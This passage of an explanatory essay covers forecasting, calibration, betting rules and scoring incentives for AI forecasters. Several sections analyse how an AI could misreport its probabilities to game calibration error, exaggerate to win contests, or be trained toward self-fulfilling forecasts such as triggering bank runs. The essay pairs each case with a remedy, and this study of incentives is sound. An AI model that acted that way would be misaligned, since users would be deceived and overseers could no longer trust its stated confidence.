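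The reply is correct, but it assumes that the agent's prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the bias disappears if the analyst knows the distribution of true values. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the true values of 30 options have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 0.5. It still halves its estimates, although it should divide them by five. On average, it expects the option it picks to be worth 1.14 but gets 0.46.

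An agent can estimate the distribution from the options themselves, as with the ten groups of governments. In the last example, the 30 estimates would have a variance of about 1.25. Errors account for 1 of this, and the remaining 0.25 is one-fifth of the total, which is the right factor. Smith and Winkler's article uses this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so does a similar article published a year later, as a co-author of the later article points out in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The approach requires a good estimate of the size of the errors and enough comparable options.

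A language model's forecast of 0.60 usually doesn't come from an explicit prior, so nobody can inspect the prior to see whether the model has shrunk its forecast enough. But we can check how often events happened when the model's forecast was about 0.60 and the market price was about 0.50. That frequency should be about 60% if the model gave the price the right weight, but it can differ from 60% if the model ignored the price, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall.

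### How much to stake on a bet at even odds

Take one such contract. It costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, so it is a bet at even odds. The AI says 0.60, but its record on liquid markets supports a weight of only one-third on its own view and two-thirds on the price. The combined probability is

0.50 + (0.60 − 0.50)/3 ≈ 0.533

Buying the contract has a positive expected profit under both probabilities, so the correction affects only how much to buy. An AI that maximised expected money would stake everything every time, because each extra dollar staked adds to its expected profit. But if 0.533 is right, its chance of having any money left after ten such bets is only about 0.2%.

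The usual alternative is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which John Kelly proposed in 1956. Successive bets multiply wealth, so their logarithms add up, and over a long series the bettor with the highest average log growth almost certainly ends up ahead. If the AI stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, and wins with probability p, its expected log growth is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

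This is highest at f = 2p − 1, so the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth at a probability of 0.60 but only 6.7% at 0.533.

| True probability | Log growth with a 20% stake | Log growth with a 6.7% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| 0.533 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.50 | −2.0% | −0.2% |

If 0.533 is right, an AI that stakes 20% of its money each time will typically have about half of its starting money left after 100 bets, even though it has a real advantage on every bet. With 6.7% stakes, it will typically have gained about 25%. Average wealth after 100 bets of 20% is misleading, because a few very lucky runs raise it to nearly four times the starting amount.

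For small advantages at even odds, log growth is roughly f(2p − 1) − f²/2, which falls to zero when the stake is twice the Kelly stake. An AI can therefore overstate its advantage by a factor of almost two and still make money, but in this example it overstates it by a factor of three. Many bettors stake only half of what the Kelly formula recommends. Here that would be 10%, with log growth of about +0.17%, so this cruder correction would also have kept the AI from losing money.

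Expected log growth is linear in p, so only the average value of p matters for a given bet, and uncertainty about p isn't in itself a reason to stake less. The reason to stake less is that an agent that seeks out disagreement with the price tends to overestimate its advantage. The weight of one-third may also be too high. Its interval went down to 0.12, and at a weight of 0.12 the probability is 0.512 and even the 6.7% stake loses 0.06% per bet.

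The formula also assumes one bet at a time. If five contracts all depend on the same election, staking 6.7% on each is closer to making a single bet of 33% than to making five independent bets.

### What different kinds of calibration guarantee

People who act on forecasts don't always need them to be calibrated at every stated value. Researchers have defined several properties of forecasts that relate directly to decisions.

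Forecasts are decision calibrated if, among the cases where they lead to the same action, the average forecast matches the observed frequency. Du and colleagues use a version of Zhao and colleagues' 2021 definition that allows a small error and covers a list of decisions chosen in advance. The umbrella decision requires only two checks, one for the days when the user carries the umbrella and one for the days when they don't. Full calibration requires eleven checks if the forecasts come in steps of 0.1.

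Swap regret measures how much more a user would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they took it, such as carrying an umbrella on every day they had left it at home, with the best replacements chosen in hindsight. A user who acts on forecasts that are calibrated at every stated value has no swap regret, which is Schervish's result in another form.

U-calibration compares a user's payoff only with that of the best single action for the whole period, which is a weaker comparison, but it covers every possible user whose payoffs are bounded. A forecaster that randomises can make the average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts, faster than any method can guarantee for calibration error. The weaker comparison is enough for a user with only two actions, because replacing one action with the other whenever it was taken is the same as always taking the other.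 A user with three or more actions could do as well as any constant action and still gain by replacing one action with another whenever it was taken.

| Property | Guarantee to someone who acts on the forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Decision calibration | For the listed decisions, they can correctly estimate the average loss from each action, including those they didn't take |
| No swap regret | They couldn't have gained by replacing any action with another throughout |
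| Low U-calibration error | They did almost as well as with the best constant action, whatever their payoffs |

None of the three guarantees informative forecasts, because a forecaster that always gives the base rate can satisfy them all. Du and colleagues also point out that two decision-calibrated models can still lead to different recommended actions for many of the same people.

These guarantees don't cover a trader whose odds change from one question to the next. In the example with 1,000 forecasts of 0.60, someone who could bet at even odds on every question would win 600 times, as guaranteed. But the trader who faces prices of 0.50 and 0.70 has a different decision problem at each price, so the AI's forecasts would have to pass a separate check at each one.

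### Imprecise probabilities and cautious rules

Some philosophers think the problem arises before the agent chooses, when it expresses ignorance as a single probability. De Pretis, Peden and Radzvilas (2024), in slides for *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, describe an agent that knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5. After ten million tosses, half of them heads, it still gives 0.5, although it now knows far more about the coin. They also object that the first 0.5 is more precise than the agent's evidence justifies.

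A Bayesian can answer that the two states differ in what the agent would do next. With a flat prior over the coin's bias, one toss that lands heads raises the ignorant agent's probability of heads to 2/3, while the informed agent's stays at 0.5. The ignorant agent should therefore pay for more tosses before betting. But if both must bet now at the same price, they should act the same way under the rule, which the critics reject.

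Their alternative is to give a range of probabilities. In Kyburg's system, the range can be a confidence interval for the relevant frequency. The agent needs a rule for acting on a range, and there are several. Suppose the range is 0.45 to 0.62 and the contract costs 0.50. The expected profit is between −0.05 and +0.12 for buying "yes", and between −0.12 and +0.05 for buying "no".

- Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case, so it abstains.
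- Interval dominance rules out an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. It rules out nothing here, and the agent picks at random.
- Minimax regret chooses the action that could fall short of the best one by the least. It buys "yes", which could fall short by 0.10, compared with 0.12 for abstaining and 0.24 for "no".
- The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, "yes" gets +0.035, so the agent buys it.

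Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in the article version of *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, tested such rules in simulated betting. In each game, a player saw four tosses of a coin and could then abstain or bet on heads or tails for the fifth at a random price. Each test was 1,000 games with the same coin, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for every setting. The coins' probability of landing heads ranged from 10% to 90%. The frequency-based players used 99%, 95% or 50% confidence intervals. The benchmark was a Bayesian who started with a flat prior and maximised expected payoff.

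No frequency-based player clearly beat the Bayesian. The best ones matched it, most reliably when they used the narrow 50% intervals. Players with wider intervals generally did worse, and those that abstained while their intervals were still wide missed profitable bets. Maximin and interval dominance had the worst average payoffs.

Two of the rules that matched the Bayesian were Hurwicz rules that gave the best case at least as much weight as the worst. In this game, both amount to comparing the price with the middle of the interval, so they treat the midpoint as if it were a probability. The third was E-admissibility, which allows any action that is best for some probability in the range. Radzvilas and colleagues report that it made the same choices as the other two, which is puzzling because their definition should allow both bets whenever the price lies inside the interval.

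The game's design favours bold betting. The prices are random, so they contain no information about the coin, and large profitable gaps are common. If the coin is fair, the price is off by 25 points on average. Losses in the game also couldn't ruin anyone. On a real market, people who may know more than the AI set the prices, so a large gap between the price and the AI's estimate is often a sign that the AI is wrong. Abstaining there when the AI's range includes the price could save money.

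Caution makes the most sense when a bad outcome is irreversible, or when the agent cares about something other than total payoff. Höltgen notes that someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst result would carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above zero. But applying this maximin rule to a market contract mostly leads to not trading, while smaller stakes reduce the risk and keep some of the profit.

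### What happens when AI forecasters bet

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from events on the prediction market Kalshi, tests this rule almost exactly. For every contract, a simulated bettor spends one dollar on "yes" or "no", whichever has the higher expected return under the model's forecast. An average return of 1 means breaking even. All models received the same news and market prices, and all events had resolved before 11 October 2025.

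| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

All five models lost money. If the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to a dollar, at least one side will have an expected return of break-even or better under any forecaster's probabilities. By its own forecasts, each model should therefore have got back an average of at least about $1 per dollar bet. GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market and a clearly lower ECE, but its bets lost 5.7 cents per dollar.

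The rankings also differ. Grok 4 comes second on the Brier score but fourth on returns, and Claude Sonnet 4 comes third on the Brier score, first on ECE and second on returns. Some of this is noise. The 95% interval for Claude's return runs from 0.81 to 1.01, which includes the returns of three of the other four models. The market's return of 0.899 is a poor measure of the quality of its prices, because a forecaster that copies the price sees no advantage on either side, and the rule, as Yang and colleagues state it, is to bet "yes" when there is a tie.

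The difference also has a systematic cause, because the Brier score depends on the absolute error in a probability, while this betting rule depends on the ratio between forecast and price. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, the model's forecast is 4% and the true probability is 1.5%. The error adds only 0.0006 to the model's expected Brier score. A bet on the contract would double the money staked on average if the forecast were right, but it actually loses a quarter of it on average. A rule that spends a full dollar on every contract, however unlikely the event or small the advantage, is especially exposed to the optimiser's curse. A bettor that shrank its forecasts towards the price, and abstained when the remaining advantage didn't cover the costs, might have done better with the same models.

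Several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event resolved, but the market became more accurate as resolution approached because it incorporated late news faster. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the last three hours. A single weight for the AI's own view would therefore be too low early on and too high near the end. About 76% of the events were in sports, and newer models may do better, so the returns in the table don't reliably show what a current system would earn on political questions.

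Prophet Arena applied one fixed rule to every model, which protects it from a bias in trading returns that developers or traders publish themselves, since people with good results are more likely to publish them. Suppose 100 trading systems with no skill each place 100 equal bets at even odds. The luckiest will win about 62 or 63 of them, a profit of roughly 25% of the money staked. If only that system's owner publishes the result, it looks like strong evidence of skill, but the system will still win only 50 of its next 100 bets on average.

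## Which scores reward an AI for reporting what it believes?

A proper score, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster its best expected result when it reports what it believes. Calibration error can reward it for reporting something else. Suppose an AI has said 0.5 ten times, and four of those events happened. It now believes that the next event has a 0.9 chance. If it says 0.5 anyway and the event happens, as it probably will, the AI's record at 0.5 will move from 4 of 10 to 5 of 11, which is closer to half.

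| Forecast for the next event | Expected ECE over all 11 forecasts | Expected Brier score on the new question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.25 |

Reporting 0.5 roughly halves the AI's expected ECE, but the user doesn't learn that the event is probable. Seidenfeld took this as an objection to aiming for short-run calibration, which rewards a forecaster for ignoring evidence.

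An AI can gain from this even if it has no bad record to repair. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. On 100 such questions, an AI that always says 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.04, all of it due to luck. An AI that reports every true probability has an expected ECE of about 0.08 if the analyst uses bins 0.1 wide, because its forecasts are spread over several bins. Its expected ECE rises to 0.48 if every distinct forecast gets its own bin. The paper also shows that on the established calibration measures, replacing all of a forecaster's answers with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are.

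An AI that learns each outcome before its next forecast can cheat more actively. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes questions that come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that can't happen and an event that must happen. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the frequency of heads will be about four percentage points away from 50% on average. The AI can avoid this gap by also forecasting 0.5 for the impossible event when the coin lands heads, and for the certain event when it lands tails. Exactly half of the events given 0.5 then happen, so the ECE is zero, but the expected Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

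Cheating can improve an AI's score on other sequences too. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any series of independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, some dishonest strategy does far better than honesty on smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. An AI can also game measures based on swap regret and U-calibration, even though these measures come with guarantees for people who act on the forecasts.

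### Calibration measures that are harder to game

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that removes the incentive to misreport when the AI makes all its forecasts before any outcome is known. The usual squared calibration error squares the average gap between forecasts and outcomes in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the questions. With T questions of similar probability p, chance adds about p(1 − p)/T to the expected error for each bin, however many forecasts the bin contains. An AI can therefore lower its expected error by using fewer bins.

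Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), works as follows:

1. Split the forecasts into two bins at a random point between 0 and 1.
2. In each bin, add up the errors (forecast minus outcome) and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible splitting points.

If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, so luck adds the same amount to the score whatever the AI forecasts. The AI can affect only the rest of the score, which depends on how far its forecasts are from the true probabilities and is zero if it reports those probabilities.

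The incentive is weak, though. On the 100 questions above, the expected ATB is 0.00241 for honest forecasts and 0.00250 for always saying 0.5. Luck causes much larger differences, so the honest AI would have little better than even odds of getting the lower score. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends these measures to questions with more than two outcomes and finds that they give consistent results across different choices of bins.

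No calibration measure can perfectly reward an AI for reporting what it believes when the AI sees each outcome before making its next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any measure that tends to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Its example is a series of fair coin tosses followed by equally many events that are certain to happen. With ten of each, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all the tosses land tails. An AI that had honestly forecast a 0.5 chance of heads each time would then have a record of 0 out of 10 at that forecast. If it dishonestly said 0.5 for the ten certain events too, its record would be 10 out of 20. If the series is long enough, such a measure will score the dishonest record better than the honest one.

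But the remaining incentive to misreport can be very small. Haghtalab and colleagues average the smooth calibration error over all possible subsets of the forecasts. An AI can't reliably cancel an old error with a new one, because a subset may include only one of them. They prove that honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Gokul and colleagues propose a score that comes closer to rewarding full honesty. It subtracts an allowance for luck from the calibration error, counts a negative result as zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. The most an AI can gain by misreporting its beliefs shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows.

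The Brier score isn't a calibration measure by itself, because honest forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25 no matter how many tosses there are. But it is simpler to use as a reward, because it makes honesty optimal without any of these constructions. Calibration error is more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

### Brier or logarithmic score?

The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that they reward an AI for reporting what it believes, but they can rank two inaccurate forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and one AI says 0.2% while another says 4%. The first AI's expected Brier score is 0.0003 worse than that of a 2% forecast, and the second's is 0.0004 worse, so the first AI does better. On the log score, the first AI is 0.028 worse and the second is only 0.006 worse, so the second does better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*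 (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that choosing a proper score also means choosing what counts as accuracy.

The two scores also differ in how much they reward precision about rare events. If an AI believes a probability is 0.001 but reports 0.010, it adds 0.00008 to its expected Brier score, the same amount as if it believes 0.500 and reports 0.509. The log score penalizes the first error about 40 times as much as the second. So an AI that learns from its Brier score has little reason to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000.

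The log score does give an AI a reason to report exactly what it believes, but it is a noisier score. A single event that happens after a forecast of 0.01% adds about as much penalty as 13 questions answered with 0.5. Developers often limit this penalty, and their method affects what the AI has reason to report. One option is to clip the forecast, as Murphy's system does. With a lower limit of 0.02, an AI that believes 0.001 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.001, but any other report from 0 to 0.02 scores the same.

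The other option, capping the penalty, makes the score improper. Suppose the cap is 4.6, which is the penalty when an event forecast at 1% happens. An AI that believes an event has a 2% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.098 if it reports 2%. If it reports 0, its penalty is 0 when the event doesn't happen and 4.6 when it does, so it expects a penalty of only 0.092 and has an incentive to call the event impossible.

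### Prizes for first place

Under a proper score, a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the probabilities it believes. But if it wants to beat other forecasters, it may do better by exaggerating. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster with this goal should typically move its reports towards 0 or 1.

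Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a 0.8 chance, and the second reports 0.9. If the first honestly reports 0.8, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.91 instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. This worsens its expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.172.

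Andrew Landgraf did this when he won the 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data-science platform. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty isn't always the best strategy in a contest with many questions, as many people had assumed it would be. A forecaster who is far ahead can make an upset less likely by moving its forecasts towards the others'. For example, suppose a contest has ten questions, and the leader knows which answer has an 80% chance on each. Its only rival forecasts 50% every time.

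| Leader gives the likelier answer | Correct answers needed to win | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 7 | 88% | 0.160 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 97% | 0.183 |

With 100 questions, an honest leader would win more than 99.9% of the time, so it would gain very little by hedging. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes.

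Exaggeration can help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, in one model of what forecasters know, the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. The exaggeration probably offsets the underconfidence that averaging causes. But an organiser who collects honest forecasts can extremise the average, which Witkowski and colleagues say works consistently better than simple averaging in practice.

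To make honesty the best strategy, Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by a lottery. They prove that no contest without a random element can always give contestants a strict incentive to be honest. Let R be a contestant's score, 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where higher is better. With n contestants, each has a chance of winning of

1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which it does by reporting what it believes. In the example with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it says 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if it says 0.95. The log score doesn't work here, because its unlimited penalty could make a contestant's chance negative.

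However, a much better forecaster wins only slightly more often than a worse one. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

The lotteries can take many questions to identify the better AI, though. Suppose one AI's expected Brier score is 0.02 better than another's. It then wins each lottery with probability 0.51, and after 100 questions it has only about a 58% chance of winning the prize. If the organiser compared average scores instead, the better AI would win about 96% of the time, assuming the scores varied as in the earlier paired-comparison example. For a contest with 100 questions, an organiser may reasonably prefer to compare average scores and accept some exaggeration in the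 forecasts.

AI contests have the same problem if developers care mainly about rank. Foresight Arena, a benchmark where AI agents forecast real events, uses an "Alpha Score" that measures how much better an agent does than the market. Its developers say they have proved this score strictly proper (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). An agent that maximises its average Alpha Score should therefore report what it believes, but a developer who wants to top a leaderboard can still gain by making the agent exaggerate its forecasts.

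A contest that divides its prize pool among many contestants can still reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose it pays in proportion to the square of each contestant's points. A safe strategy that earns 20 points gets 400 shares of the pool. A risky strategy that earns 10 or 30 points with equal probability also averages 20 points, but it gets 100 or 900 shares, an average of 500. Honesty is safest when each contestant's payment rises linearly with its own proper score and doesn't depend on its rank.

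### Training an AI on its scores

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that received a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, an answer gets the same reward whether the model states 51% or 99% confidence, so the model doesn't learn to state its confidence honestly.

When the model can choose its own answer, the Brier score alone also rewards it for choosing one it knows is wrong. Take the question "Who will be the next prime minister?" If the model names a candidate with a 60% chance and reports 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it names someone who can't win and reports 0, its penalty is 0.

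Combining the two rewards solves both problems. Let q be the chance that the answer is correct and c the stated confidence. With 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward is

q − [(q − c)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (q − c)²

This is highest when the model picks the answer with the largest q and sets c equal to q. The table is for a model that states its confidence honestly.

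| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log score doesn't work as well here. If the log penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the 60% answer has an expected reward of −0.07, so the model would do better to name the impossible candidate.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on questions with known answers. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse. Adding the Brier term improved calibration substantially without making the answers less accurate.

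Forecasting researchers have used similar rewards. Dai and colleagues report that Chandak and colleagues (2025) combined the Brier score with accuracy for open-ended questions, and that Turtel and colleagues (2026) used the log score for yes/no questions. A proper score is enough for yes/no questions because the model can't switch to an easier question. Turtel and colleagues reported in 2025 that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of prediction-market questions matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated.

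Training on outcomes is noisy. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is 1/6, but on any single roll some other forecast gets a higher reward. To see how much this matters, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained a small model only on outcomes drawn at random with those chances. In one run, the model learned almost as well as one trained on the real answers. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than one rewarded only for using the right format.

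Levy therefore trained his main models on market prices instead of outcomes. He took the 512 yes/no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, gave the models a short news summary for each, and used the log score to reward forecasts close to the current price. After training, the forecasts of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were closer to the prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

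This result shows that a small model can learn to imitate a market, not that it predicts events better. A price is a much less noisy target than an outcome. If the price is typically five percentage points away from the true probability, its squared error is 0.0025, while the outcome of an event with a 30% chance has a variance of 0.21. But the noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, while a consistent error in market prices remains. Training a model only to match prices also doesn't reward it for departing from them when they are wrong.

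Levy thinks earlier attempts had weaker results because they used outcomes. His training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may also have put outcomes at a disadvantage. GRPO generates and scores several answers to the same question. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can undo the benefit of a proper score. Suppose the model gives two answers to the question about the die, 1/6 and 0.02. The second scores slightly better when the die doesn't land on six, and much worse when it does. Its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.160 compared with 0.139 for the honest answer. But with only two answers, the division always turns the rewards into +1 and −1, however far apart they were. The 0.02 answer therefore gets +1 on five rolls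 out of six and −1 on the sixth, and training pushes the model towards it.

With more answers per question, the push still tends to be towards the more likely outcome. Developers can avoid it by subtracting the average without dividing. Levy's training on prices didn't have this problem, because the price doesn't vary by chance and the forecast closest to it always gets the highest reward.

A similar bias can enter when developers select training examples. Dai and colleagues mention that Halawi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on cases where the model had done better than human forecasters. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the human crowd correctly forecasts 60%. A model that also forecasts 60% never beats the crowd, but one that forecasts 90% beats it whenever the event happens. This selection therefore favours exaggeration, as a prize for first place does, unless developers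 also discard forecasts far from the crowd's.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scores reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If that probability is below 0.5, depositors stay calm, and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 0.5 or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%.

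| Published forecast | Chance of failure | Expected calibration gap over many such banks | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 10% | close to 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 99% | close to 0 | 0.01 |

Each forecast becomes correct once the AI publishes it. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point. An AI that said 0.99 about hundreds of banks would have an excellent calibration record, even though it had caused most of the failures. Its Brier and log scores would also be better than if it had said 0.10, because a bank run makes the outcome more predictable. Training on the scores of published forecasts would therefore reinforce the higher number, even if the AI didn't want banks to fail.

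A proper score can even favour an inaccurate forecast when publishing the forecast changes the chance of the event. Suppose the chance of a fuel shortage is 20% if the AI forecasts 0%, and rises by five percentage points for every ten added to the forecast, because people start to hoard. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 40%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% has a better expected score, 0.20. A calibration check would catch this lie, because events given a probability of 0% would happen 20% of the time, but it wouldn't catch the AI that caused the bank runs.

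*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point. A fixed point is a forecast that the AI still believes after accounting for the forecast's own effect. For yes/no questions, some scores bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, provided that the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. The paper also proves that no score can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

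Another remedy is to reward the AI only for forecasts that can't influence events, so that it gains nothing by trying to influence them. A developer could keep a random 5% of forecasts secret and reward only those, or train the AI on questions that have already resolved. Either way, however, the AI learns to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecast. If the chance of a fuel shortage is 20% without a published forecast, the AI will forecast 20%, even if publishing that number raises the chance to 30%.

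In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson proposes making two or more AIs compete when someone uses their forecasts to choose an action. Each AI's reward is its own score minus its competitor's, much like the subtraction in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery. If a bank run makes the outcome easier for both AIs to predict, both scores improve equally and neither AI gains. This works best when the AIs have similar knowledge. An AI that predicted better than its competitor only after a bank run would still benefit from starting one.
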